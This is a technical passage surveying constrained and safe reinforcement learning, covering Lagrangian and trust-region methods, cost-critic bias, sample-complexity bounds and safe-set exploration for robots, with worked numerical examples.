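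A single multiplier, or penalty weight, for the whole environment is also crude, since a robot may need a high weight near the shelves and none in open space. A neural network can learn a separate multiplier for each state, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the oscillation worse. One reason is that the network generalises from dangerous states to safe ones nearby and penalises those too. Both that paper and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) stabilise the multiplier with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second penalty term to the usual one.

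### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) so that every policy during training would meet the constraint at least approximately. At each update, CPO calculates how far the policy can move towards higher reward without exceeding the constraint limit, instead of gradually adjusting a Lagrange multiplier over the course of training.

To do this, it has to predict the cost of a policy that the robot has never run. CPO uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more reward or cost the action leads to than the current policy's average in that state. The new policy solves:

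maximise E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages, and π_k is the current policy. KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The last condition defines the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the prediction to be reasonable.

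The prediction is imperfect because the averages use states that the old policy visited and actions that the new policy would take there. Suppose a small change in steering makes the robot enter a new aisle more often. The records contain little about that aisle, so the prediction may miss its hazards. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

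Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by 1,400ε, which is 14 even if ε is only 0.01. The bound is valid but far too loose to certify that a particular update is safe.

The practical algorithm adds further errors because it replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and estimates everything from a finite batch. If the resulting policy exceeds the budget and no policy within the trust region appears to satisfy it, CPO makes a *recovery* update, which reduces cost and ignores reward. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that this recovery is often difficult and may not work well in practice.

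CPO did well in its original tests. Achiam and colleagues trained a point robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in circles within a safe region. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. On the point robot's tasks, the cost followed the budget almost exactly, while the primal-dual method usually ended within the budget but often strayed from it during training. In most of these tests, however, CPO limited an inflated cost, which was the actual cost plus the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. That safety margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

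Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did at least as well as CPO in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. CPO-type methods kept rewards close to those of unconstrained learning but became less safe on robots with many joints.

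### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) switches between improving reward and reducing cost, instead of weighting cost with a Lagrange multiplier. Its algorithm, constraint-rectified policy optimisation, estimates the current policy's cost and compares it with the budget plus a small tolerance. If the cost is within that limit, the next update increases reward and ignores cost. Otherwise, it reduces cost and ignores reward.

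This removes the wait for the multiplier to rise. Suppose the robot starts by always taking the short path, and each update changes p by 0.02. It reaches p = 0.5 after 25 updates, or 2,500 episodes. By then it has had about 380 collisions, while the budget allows 250. After that, with no tolerance, it alternates between p = 0.50 and p = 0.52, so its expected cost stays at or below 0.104.

In practice, the robot has to estimate the cost before deciding which way to move. A policy with an expected cost of 0.12 is over the budget, but about a third of 100-episode batches would have ten collisions or fewer and pass the test. The algorithm would then push the policy further towards the short path.

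Xu and colleagues prove that, after T updates of CRPO, both the shortfall in reward and the excess over the budget shrink in proportion to 1/√T. In the best comparable result they cite for a primal-dual method with neural networks or other function approximators, the excess shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4). Halving the excess takes 4 times as many updates under the first bound and 16 times as many under the second. The CRPO guarantee covers a policy chosen at random from those that passed the cost test, so it does not ensure that every policy during training was safe.

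### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Methods that use a Lagrange multiplier, a trust region or a switching rule control the average cost over many episodes. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) aims to keep the total cost of each episode within the budget d by adding the remaining budget to the state. Without discounting, this new entry starts at d and falls by the cost of each step.

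Once the remaining budget is negative, the method replaces the usual reward with a large penalty. In theory the penalty is infinite, so the best policy never exceeds the budget if staying within it is possible. The constraint is now part of the environment, so the rest is ordinary reinforcement learning. Sootla and colleagues implement the method as a wrapper around the simulator, so it works with almost any learning algorithm. They can also train one policy to handle a range of budgets by varying the starting budget.

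In the two-path example, one collision has a cost of 1, ten times the budget, so an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget rules out any episode with a collision and the robot must take the long path. A computer needs a finite penalty, which the designer has to choose. If the penalty reduces the return by n after a collision, the short path is worth 10 − 0.2n, and the robot chooses the long path only when n is above 20, the same threshold as before. The robot also has to learn from experience which actions use up the budget, so it can still exceed the budget before it is trained.

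### Learning about harm by causing it

These algorithms learn about harm only from the costs the robot has incurred. If no episode in a batch contains a collision, the estimated cost is zero and the data don't show which actions to avoid. Suppose a policy has a serious accident in one episode out of 1,000. About 90% of 100-episode batches will contain no accident, and each update on those batches may make the accident more likely.

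Near misses often don't help an algorithm learn to satisfy the constraint. Wagner and colleagues note that in Safety Gymnasium's navigation tasks, the robot may incur a cost only when it touches a hazard. Passing a centimetre away then has the same cost as staying across the room.

Even a policy that aims well can cause harm, because it chooses actions partly at random. A typical policy network outputs an average motor command, and the program adds random noise so that the robot tries variations. Suppose the robot aims to pass 10 centimetres from a shelf, and the noise shifts it sideways at each step with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The chance of touching the shelf is about 2.3% per step, or about 90% over 100 steps if the shifts are independent. The expected cost includes this risk, but the algorithm has to learn how large the risk is, and the noise is often greatest early in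 training, when the algorithm has the least data.

### A cost critic that underestimates

The critic that predicts future cost can cause constraint violations. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that it systematically underestimates this cost.

Suppose two actions each have a true expected cost of 0.2, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But at least one of them will be 0.1 three-quarters of the time, so if the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate averages only 0.15. Choosing the minimum favours actions whose costs the critic underestimates. When the critic uses these low values as targets for earlier states, the error spreads to its estimates for those states too.

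To test for this, Gao and colleagues trained agents with CPO and with a PID-controlled multiplier. At various points in training, they compared the critic's predictions with the actual discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The predictions were consistently too low for both algorithms.

Their remedy, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost near places where harm has occurred. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, compressed into shorter vectors. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in memory and computes

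c_I = √(Σ ξ / (ℓ² + ξ))

Here ℓ is the distance to a stored state and ξ is 0.001. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, a squared distance of 0.001 adds 0.5, and a squared distance of 0.1 adds only about 0.01. The program adds this *intrinsic cost* to the real one when it trains the critic. It gives the intrinsic cost more weight if the critic has been underestimating and less if it has been overestimating, and the weight shrinks as training goes on.

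Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks: four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. They used six random seeds per task, with 10 million steps per run and a budget of 25. MICE reduced violations on the navigation tasks and stayed within the budget throughout training on the running tasks. Its returns were similar to or better than those of the other methods. The bias in its critic also moved close to zero. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

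MICE's benefit might come partly from extra caution, since an added cost leaves less of the budget for real costs. To check this, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Returns fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3, so a uniform increase in estimated cost isn't enough. But MICE concentrates its caution near known hazards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting the critic and how much from a well-placed safety margin.

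The agent also has to encounter unsafe situations before MICE can store them in its memory. For autonomous driving, where collecting unsafe examples would be too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets instead.

### Training with a budget of zero

Wagner and colleagues' SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) is designed for a budget of zero. With that budget, CPO tends to get stuck in recovery updates, whereas SB-TRPO gives some weight to reward in every update.

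The method first computes two possible changes to the policy within the trust region, one that increases reward the most and one that reduces cost the most. It then mixes them, using as much of the reward change as it can while still achieving a set fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. Suppose the reward change would raise the cost by 1 and the cost change would lower it by 4. At the default fraction of 75%, the mixture has to lower the cost by 3, so it consists of 20% reward change and 80% cost change. With a fraction of 100%, the method becomes essentially CPO.

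Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms, all with a cost budget of zero. They trained each algorithm for 20 million steps on each of five random seeds. The table shows results from the end of training: the average reward and the share of episodes without any cost. TRPO-Lagrangian combines a trust region with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

| Algorithm | Car Circle | Car Push | Car Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
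|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13, 81% | −0.21, 89% | 0.29, 75% | 21, 33% |
| PID multiplier | 1.3, 91% | −0.99, 72% | −0.79, 69% | 0.71, 95% |
| CPO | 0.96, 99% | −1.4, 93% | −0.89, 82% | −3.8, 99% |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 99% | 0.53, 71% | 2.1, 66% | 49, 98% |

On Car Circle and Swimmer Velocity, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO, or nearly so, and earned far more reward. On the other two tasks, SB-TRPO earned a positive reward, but about a third of its episodes had some cost. CPO was safer there mainly because it did so little. In the videos of Car Goal, the CPO robot avoided the part of the course where the task takes place.

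The update directions support this explanation. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the direction in which reward rises fastest. An angle of 90 degrees means no first-order gain in reward, and a larger angle means a loss. CPO's updates were mostly around 90 degrees or above, while SB-TRPO's on Car Circle were mostly between 60 and 70.

A positive budget also fixes part of this problem. On Car Circle, raising CPO's budget from zero to 15 increased its *safe reward*, which counts episodes with any cost as zero, from 0.96 to 8.3. But its share of episodes without cost fell from 99% to 54%. On Point Goal, a related algorithm called C-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.2 and 66% of episodes without cost at a budget of 15. SB-TRPO had 1.6 and 68% on the same task. So SB-TRPO's advantage over older methods is large when they also have a zero budget, but on some tasks it is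 much smaller when they have a positive budget.

The main version of SB-TRPO has no critics and uses the recorded totals directly, so underestimation by a cost critic cannot explain its remaining harmful episodes. On Car Goal at the same setting, a version with critics earned more reward but was less safe, with 40% of episodes free of cost compared with 66% for the main version. Raising the required fraction from 75% to 80% increased the share of cost-free episodes for the version with critics to 62%. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining harm partly to rare cost signals and to noise from limited data, which affect all the methods they tested.

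### Where these methods are useful

These algorithms are best suited to training in a simulator. Their main strength is that they scale to large problems. The linear program for a CMDP needs a list of states, whereas Achiam and colleagues trained a humanoid whose state has 102 numbers and whose policy network has thousands of weights. The algorithms need no model of the environment and no safe policy to start from, though CPO's theoretical guarantee assumes a safe starting policy.

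Constrained learning algorithms can also find a workable trade-off between reward and cost when a fixed penalty does not. On the four-legged robot's circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO adjusted the trade-off during training, and the robot learned to earn reward while keeping costs down.

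Even so, only testing can show how safe the final policy is, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when deploying a policy trained with their method.

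## What it costs in data to respect the constraint

A better algorithm can reduce the harm an agent causes while it learns, but no algorithm can eliminate it without prior knowledge.

Suppose a robot must go through one of two closed doors. One is safe, and behind the other is a staircase that the robot will fall down. The robot has tried neither door, and everything it can observe beforehand is the same whether the staircase is on the left or the right. Whatever its algorithm, it therefore picks the left door with the same probability p in both cases. It falls with probability p if the staircase is on the left and 1 − p if it is on the right. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, the expected cost of the robot's first policy is at least five times the budget in one of the two cases.

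Each world has a perfectly safe policy, but the robot doesn't know which policy that is. The risk of harm can rise with the number of doors. If only one of ten doors is safe, then for any algorithm there is some arrangement in which the robot's first choice does harm with probability at least 0.9.

The argument doesn't apply if the robot knows it can stay where it is without harm, but then it already knows a safe policy. It also doesn't apply to a budget of 0.5, because the robot could choose a door by tossing a coin and meet that budget in both worlds. And it covers only the first episode. After one fall the robot knows which door to avoid, so the total harm can still be limited. If the doors are only sometimes dangerous, the robot needs more attempts to learn which to avoid, and the theory of constrained learning is largely about how many attempts that takes.

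### Two ways to count violations

Before comparing theorems, we need to know what they count. Suppose the agent runs policies π₁, …, π_K in K episodes with a budget of d. Some researchers add up the differences between cost and budget first, and only then replace a negative total with zero:

cancelling count = max(0, Σ (J_c(π_k) − d))

Others add up only the excesses, which gives the cost regret of the previous section:

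excess-only count = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d)

Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 0 and one with an expected cost of 50. After 1,000 episodes, the cancelling count is zero, because each policy that exceeds the budget by 25 is offset by one that falls 25 below it. The excess-only count is 12,500, because it includes only the 500 policies that each exceeded the budget by 25.

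A limit on the excess-only count, unlike one on the cancelling count, also limits how many policies can exceed the budget by a given amount or more. If the total is at most 1,000, no more than 40 policies can have exceeded the budget by 25 or more.

### The price of a good final policy

The easiest guarantees to state concern only the policy that the agent returns when learning ends. Some of them depend on the Slater constant from the discussion of zero budgets, which in symbols is:

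ζ = max over all π of (d − J_c(π))

With a budget of 25, ζ is 10 if the safest policy's expected cost is 15, and 1 if that cost is 24.

Theorists distinguish two goals for the learned policy. Both require its expected return to be within ε of the best possible within the budget. *Relaxed feasibility* allows its expected cost to exceed the budget by up to ε, while *strict feasibility* allows no excess. The agent must meet the chosen goal with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ.

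Liu, Li and Yang prove that their algorithm reaches these goals after roughly the following numbers of episodes:

relaxed: SAH³/ε²

strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The reward and the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and H, and ε is on the same scale. The formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ.

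The relaxed formula is easier to read as SAH × (H/ε)². The first factor, SAH, is the number of combinations of state, action and step to learn about, since the transition probabilities may change from step to step. The second factor is the usual number of samples needed to estimate an average between 0 and H to within ε. For a storeroom with 1,000 states, 4 actions, 100 steps per episode and ε = 5, the formula gives 160 million episodes, or about 50 years of driving at a tenth of a second per step.

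Learning without any constraint also takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. If a designer can accept a small violation, adding the constraint therefore doesn't change the order of magnitude of the data needed.

### Where the Slater constant enters

Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm builds a model of the environment by counting what followed each action. Where it has little data, it raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost, so that rarely tried actions look attractive. It then plans within this model by a primal-dual method. The multiplier changes only during this planning, and the robot runs a mixture of the policies that the planner produces along the way.

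Because the algorithm deliberately underestimates costs, the robot tends to exceed its budget d while data are scarce. The total excess after K episodes grows at most in proportion to √(SAH³K). For strict feasibility, the algorithm plans with a slightly smaller budget, d − Δ. This lowers the total cost by about KΔ, which offsets the excess once K reaches about SAH³/Δ².

A larger Δ would get there sooner but would lower the return. To see by how much, suppose the robot follows the best feasible policy but switches to the safest one in a fraction w of episodes. Its expected cost is then at most d − wζ, so w = Δ/ζ is enough to create the margin. The return falls by at most wH, which is ΔH/ζ. To keep this loss to half of ε, the algorithm sets

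Δ = εζ/(2H).

Substituting this value for Δ in SAH³/Δ² gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), ignoring a factor of 4. When ζ is small, even a thin safety margin greatly reduces the reward, so the margin has to be thinner still, which requires more samples.

The strict goal therefore multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ². With H = 100 and ζ = 10, this factor is 100, so the 50 years of driving become 5,000 years. If ζ is 1 instead, the factor is 10,000 and the driving takes 500,000 years. Under relaxed feasibility, the number of episodes does not depend on ζ, because the algorithm loosens the budget by ε/2 and so always has at least that much room.

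### Why no algorithm avoids the price

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that no algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/ζ² in the worst case. They illustrate the reason with a choice between two actions. Their constraint requires a second reward to reach a threshold, but the example works the same way with costs.

The first action pays H and has an expected cost of d + ζ. The second pays nothing and has an expected cost of d − ζ. The best feasible policy takes each half the time and earns H/2. Now suppose the agent has estimated everything correctly except the cost of the second action, which it overestimates by a small amount e. To stay within the budget on its own figures, it must take the second action with probability

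ζ/(2ζ − e) ≈ 1/2 + e/(4ζ),

and it loses about He/(4ζ) in return. With H = 100 and e = 0.1, the loss is about 0.25 when ζ = 10 and about 2.6 when ζ = 1. The same error in the other direction would make the agent take the second action too rarely and exceed the budget.

To lose no more than ε, the agent must therefore estimate the cost to within an amount proportional to εζ/H. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this error, which gives the factor H²/ζ².

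The full proof uses a family of decision processes that differ only in how likely one action is to keep the agent in one particular state. Vaswani and colleagues show that any algorithm that reliably achieves the strict goal needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples to tell them apart. In discounted problems, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the episode length H. Their result holds even for an agent with a simulator that it can start in any state, whereas a real robot has to travel to a state before it can try anything there. Liu, Li and Yang point out that an agent with such a simulator could always imitate the robot, so the robot cannot need fewer samples. They conclude that their own strict bound is the best possible, up to constants and logarithms.

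Adding constraints further increases the data needed. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) extend the simulator-based method to n constraints in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. Their sample bound grows in proportion to n for the relaxed goal and n³ for the strict one, so going from one constraint to three multiplies it by 3 and 27 respectively. The cubic growth may come from the proof, since the bound for an earlier strict method they cite grows only in proportion to n, though it depends more heavily on the horizon 1/(1 − γ).

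### What "strict" leaves open

"Strict" describes the policy the agent returns at the end. The policies it runs during learning can exceed the budget, and Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm makes this more likely by deliberately underestimating costs. Their violation measure is the cancelling count, so cautious policies late in training can offset harmful ones early on. Vaswani and colleagues and Buckley and colleagues don't need to count violations during learning, because all their data come from a simulator.

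The returned policy is a mixture of all the policies that Liu, Li and Yang's agent ran during training. The robot picks one at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. An equal mixture of two policies with expected costs of 0 and 50 meets a budget of 25, even though half of its episodes follow a policy with twice the permitted cost. A CMDP allows this, but a designer who reads "zero violation" may expect every policy in the mixture to meet the budget.

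### Staying within the budget while learning

In the argument about the two doors, the robot knew nothing. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show what it gains from knowing one *strictly safe* policy, a policy whose expected cost is below the budget. They measure performance by *regret*, the total return the agent loses by not following the best feasible policy from the start.

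Their first algorithm requires a strictly safe policy and its expected cost. It estimates rewards optimistically to encourage exploration, but estimates costs pessimistically. At first it runs only the known policy, until it has enough data to confirm that this policy is comfortably within the budget even under the pessimistic estimates. It then uses a linear program to find and run the policy with the highest optimistic reward among all those that pass the same test.

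With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs is within the budget, so both counts are zero. The regret grows in proportion to √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K, and the agent has to run four times as many episodes to halve it.

The earlier two-path example shows why one safe policy is enough to begin exploring. Suppose the long path is known to be free of collisions, the robot has never tried the short one, and it can collide at most once per episode. With a budget of 0.1, the robot can take the short path in 10% of episodes, and its expected cost will stay within the budget even if the short path causes a collision every time.

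After 1,000 episodes the agent has tried the short path about 100 times and had about 20 collisions. These data support a fairly confident upper bound of 0.3 on the collision probability, so the agent can raise its use of the short path to a third of episodes. As the upper bound falls towards the true value of 0.2, the permitted share rises towards one half, the share under the best feasible policy. The average return rises from 6.4 to 7.3 and then towards 8.

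This works only because the budget is positive. With a budget of zero, the robot could never try the short path, no matter how safe it was.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm is for an agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its expected cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. The agent tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number, and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. The regret still grows as √K, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues. Earlier algorithms with comparable regret had bounds on violation that grew as √K.

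That result uses the cancelling count, and the cancellation does real work in the proof. The savings from the tightened budget grow at the same rate as the possible overspending from estimation errors, and the two offset each other. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an excess-only count that keeps growing. The constant can also be enormous. It is roughly

H⁵S³A/(d − c₀)²,

where c₀ is the expected cost of the unknown safe policy. This is about what the agent would accumulate if it broke the constraint as badly as possible for the first H⁴S³A/(d − c₀)² episodes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm violates the constraint in its early episodes.

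### Several objectives, and the price of finding a safe policy

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-violation guarantee to agents with several rewards, such as speed and low battery use. Usually no single policy is best for all of them, so the designer states how much each one matters. The algorithm looks for a safe policy that fits those preferences and that no other safe policy beats on one objective without losing on another. Its shortfall on a score that combines the objectives shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds of learning. Each round takes one episode for the main policy and one more for each objective, because the agent must also learn how well it could do on each objective alone.

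The agent again starts with a strictly safe policy and its costs. In each round it works out a promising new policy and the highest cost that policy could have, given the data. It then chooses at random between the new policy and the safe one, setting the odds so that the mixture stays within budget even if the new policy has that highest cost. In the two-path example, its first policy would choose the long path with probability at least 0.9, as calculated above. The agent can therefore start to explore in the first episode, whereas Liu, Zhou and colleagues' agent must first run only the safe policy for a while. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy in the whole run exceeds its budget. They count each policy's excess separately, so a policy that stays under budget can't offset one that goes over.

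A second version explores before anyone has stated a preference. It collects one set of data with safe policies and can then compute a policy for any preference. This is useful when data are hard to collect, because a designer can change their mind about speed and battery use without running the robot again.

Li and colleagues also work out what it costs to do without some of the prior knowledge. Suppose the agent has a safe policy but doesn't know its expected cost. It can run that policy repeatedly and measure the cost, which breaks no constraint but takes time. For limits on the total cost of an episode, the number of episodes is at most

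1 + 8H² ln(4nT/δ)/m²,

where n is the number of constraints and m is the smallest margin between the policy's costs and their budgets. For one constraint, H = 100, a million training episodes and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 14,600 episodes if the margin is 10. If the margin is 1, the bound is about 1.5 million, which is more than the whole training run. A very cautious starting policy is therefore worth having even if it earns little reward.

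If the agent has no safe policy, it has to find one first. Li and colleagues do this by running two learning procedures against each other. One changes the policy to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, and the other shifts the weight towards whichever constraint the policies meet least well. The search stops when the recorded costs show with high confidence that each cost, averaged over the policies, is below its budget. The agent can then act safely on average by choosing one of these policies at random, even though some of them may exceed a budget individually.

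The agent can break constraints while it searches for a safe policy, but not afterwards. The search takes on the order of (H⁴S²A + nH²)/m² episodes, where m is now the margin of the safest policy that exists. The total excess is at most H times the number of episodes in the search.

The table shows what the formulas give for a toy storeroom with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and one constraint. The margin and ε are both 1, and the figures again leave out constants and logarithms.

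| Result | Prior knowledge about safety | What the guarantee covers | Size of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and Yang, relaxed | None | The returned policy, within 1 of the budget | 20,000 episodes |
| Liu, Li and Yang, strict | The Slater constant | The returned policy, within the budget | 2 million episodes |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, zero violation | A safe policy and its cost | Every policy | 20 million episodes with only the safe policy |
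| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, bounded violation | The cost of an unknown safe policy | Total violation, cancelling count | 200 million units of cost |
| Li and colleagues, no known policy | That a safe policy exists | Total violation, excess-only count | 20 million units of cost |

Of the results in the last two rows, the newer one has a bound ten times smaller, even though it uses a stricter count and assumes less prior knowledge. The ratio between the two bounds is the number of states, here ten, so the advantage grows as states are added.

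The figures are useful for comparing how the bounds grow, but they don't predict how long training would take. They leave out constants, which can be large. In Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm, the bonus for a little-tried action starts out higher than any return the robot could earn. In the toy storeroom, with δ = 0.05, the robot would have to try an action more than 2,000 times in the same state and at the same step before the bonus dropped below that level. However, these are worst-case bounds, and an easy problem may need far less data.

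### The limits of counting states

All these theorems assume finite sets of states and actions, and an agent that knows exactly which state it is in. The algorithms learn about each state separately, so a robot that collides with one shelf a thousand times learns nothing about the next shelf. This is manageable for a small grid, but a robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states, and the bounds above grow with S, S² or S³.

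A neural network can generalise from one shelf to the next, but the proofs don't cover this kind of function approximation, which Liu, Li and Yang leave to future research. Guarantees exist for continuous spaces, but they depend on assumptions about how the environment behaves between the points where the agent has data, instead of on the number of states.

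## Methods that stay safe throughout learning

An agent cannot be safe from its first episode unless it knows something in advance, as the example of the two closed doors showed. Methods that keep an agent safe throughout learning differ mainly in what the agent knows beforehand. This may be a way back to the start, a pattern in where the dangers are, a record of past accidents, or a cautious policy that already works.

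### Being able to get back

Moldovan and Abbeel give the agent a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each version of the environment that the agent considers possible. Safety at level δ, as defined earlier, then requires a single return policy for which

E[probability of reaching the start from s_T] ≥ δ

Here s_T is the robot's state at step T, when someone calls off the experiment and recalls the robot. The average is over the belief, the robot's route and T. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at every step, so with γ = 0.99 it comes after about 100 steps on average.

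This definition applies to whole policies, because the same place can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses an oily patch. If it crosses once in each direction, it has about a 90% chance of getting home. If it crosses 20 times, the chance falls to 36%. Both policies use the same places, so a list of permitted places would have to allow both or neither.

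Averaging over the possible environments can also mislead. Suppose a robot can only get back by lift, and it thinks the lift is equally likely to always work or never work. It has a 50% chance of being stranded, however many times it tries. But in the averaged environment, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying seems certain to get back.

Moldovan and Abbeel still plan with the average probabilities, because that is efficient, but they subtract a correction for disagreement between the possible environments:

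b(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

The sum runs over the next states s′, P is the transition probability in one possible environment, and p is its average over the belief. The correction is zero if the agent is certain of the probabilities and negative otherwise. For the lift, going up and staying put each contribute −0.25, for a total of −0.5.

The computation then has two steps:

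1. For every state, the program finds the return policy with the highest value v(s), which is the average probability of getting home plus all the corrections on the way.
2. It finds the policy that explores best, subject to E[Σ γᵗ((1 − γ)v(s_t) + γb(s_t, a_t))] ≥ δ.

The first step is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the second is a CMDP that the linear program can solve. The robot takes one action, the program updates the belief with the outcome, and both steps run again.

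Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected figure never exceeds the true probability of return, so every policy that passes the test is safe at level δ. But the test can be very strict. For the lift, v = −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5v, which gives v = 0, although the true probability of getting home is 0.5. The robot would not take the lift down even if the designer had set δ at 0.4. Moldovan and Abbeel use this stricter test because the exact problem is NP-hard.

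The agent also needs a belief that connects places it has seen with places it has not. If it treats every patch of floor as unrelated to the others, it can learn about a patch only by driving onto it. Moldovan and Abbeel note that safe exploration usually requires such connections, but leave the designer to supply them.

### Growing a safe set from what is already known

An agent can estimate a state's safety from nearby states, since ground next to firm ground is probably firm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduces SNO-MDP, an algorithm built on this idea. Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), which must be at least a threshold h at every step. One of the paper's examples is a Mars rover, which can judge the terrain properly only after landing.

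The agent knows where each action leads, and actions have no random effects. Returning to a state is therefore no riskier than visiting it the first time, so safety can be a property of states. The agent starts with a few states known to be safe, and knows a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is the most that g can change per unit of distance.

The algorithm estimates g with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that uses measurements at some points to predict the value at every other point, with an uncertainty that grows away from the data. If the prediction is μ(s) and its standard deviation is σ(s), the confidence bounds are

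l(s) = μ(s) − √β σ(s)

u(s) = μ(s) + √β σ(s)

The factor β depends on the measurement noise, the assumed complexity of g and the allowed probability of failure. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds found so far.

The *safe set* contains the states that the agent has grounds to treat as safe. A new state s can join if some state s′ already in the set satisfies

l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose h is 0, L is 0.2 per metre, and the lower bound at the edge of the safe set is 0.6. Every state within 3 metres of that edge then passes this test. If more measurements raise the lower bound to 0.8, the radius grows to 4 metres. The agent must also be able to enter the new state in one step from the old safe set, and to get back to that set through states that pass the test. Firm ground at the bottom of a one-way drop is therefore excluded from the safe set, because the agent can't get back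 up.

To expand the set, the agent considers states whose upper bound u, put in place of l in the test above, would admit at least one more state. Among these, it travels to the one with the widest gap between its bounds, because a measurement there can change more. For example, it chooses a state with bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 over one with bounds of 0.5 and 0.6. It ignores uncertain states deep inside the set if even the best possible result there would not extend the set.

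Wachi and Sui prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every state the agent visits is safe. They also prove that after a finite number of steps the safe set includes every state the agent could have certified as safe to a given accuracy. The agent then looks for reward inside this set.

Mapping the whole safe region can waste a lot of time if the reward is near the agent's starting point. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test for stopping early. The agent plans using the highest plausible reward for states that might be safe but are not yet certified, and the lowest plausible reward for certified states. If the best plan still stays inside the certified region, expanding the region further cannot improve the policy, so the agent stops expanding it.

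The safety theorem depends on the designer's values for L and the complexity of g. If the ground can drop more steeply than L allows, the 3-metre radius may include a cliff. In their grid experiments, Wachi and Sui set β to 2 throughout instead of calculating it from the theorem's formula.

Gaussian processes are also slow, because the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents a faster algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP. It grows its safe set in much the same way but estimates g(s) by a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of s. The program stores a few running sums for each state. A new measurement changes only the sums for nearby states, so the time per update stays constant as the agent collects data.

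The method needs the Lipschitz constant but makes no further assumption about the complexity of g. The error bound is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks with more measurements. With the settings for the 20-by-20 grid, the bound is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement and 0.10 after a hundred. It cannot fall below 0.08, because g may differ between s and the nearby points measured. The safe set therefore grows more conservatively, and Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more measurements than SNO-MDP.

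They also tested both algorithms on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds and entered no unsafe states, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and entered one. The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe and SNO-MDP 674. That comparison is doubtful because the grid has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, and because SNO-MDP used its early-stopping test, which deliberately leaves some safe states uncertified. The gain in speed is much better supported, since it follows from how the two estimators work.

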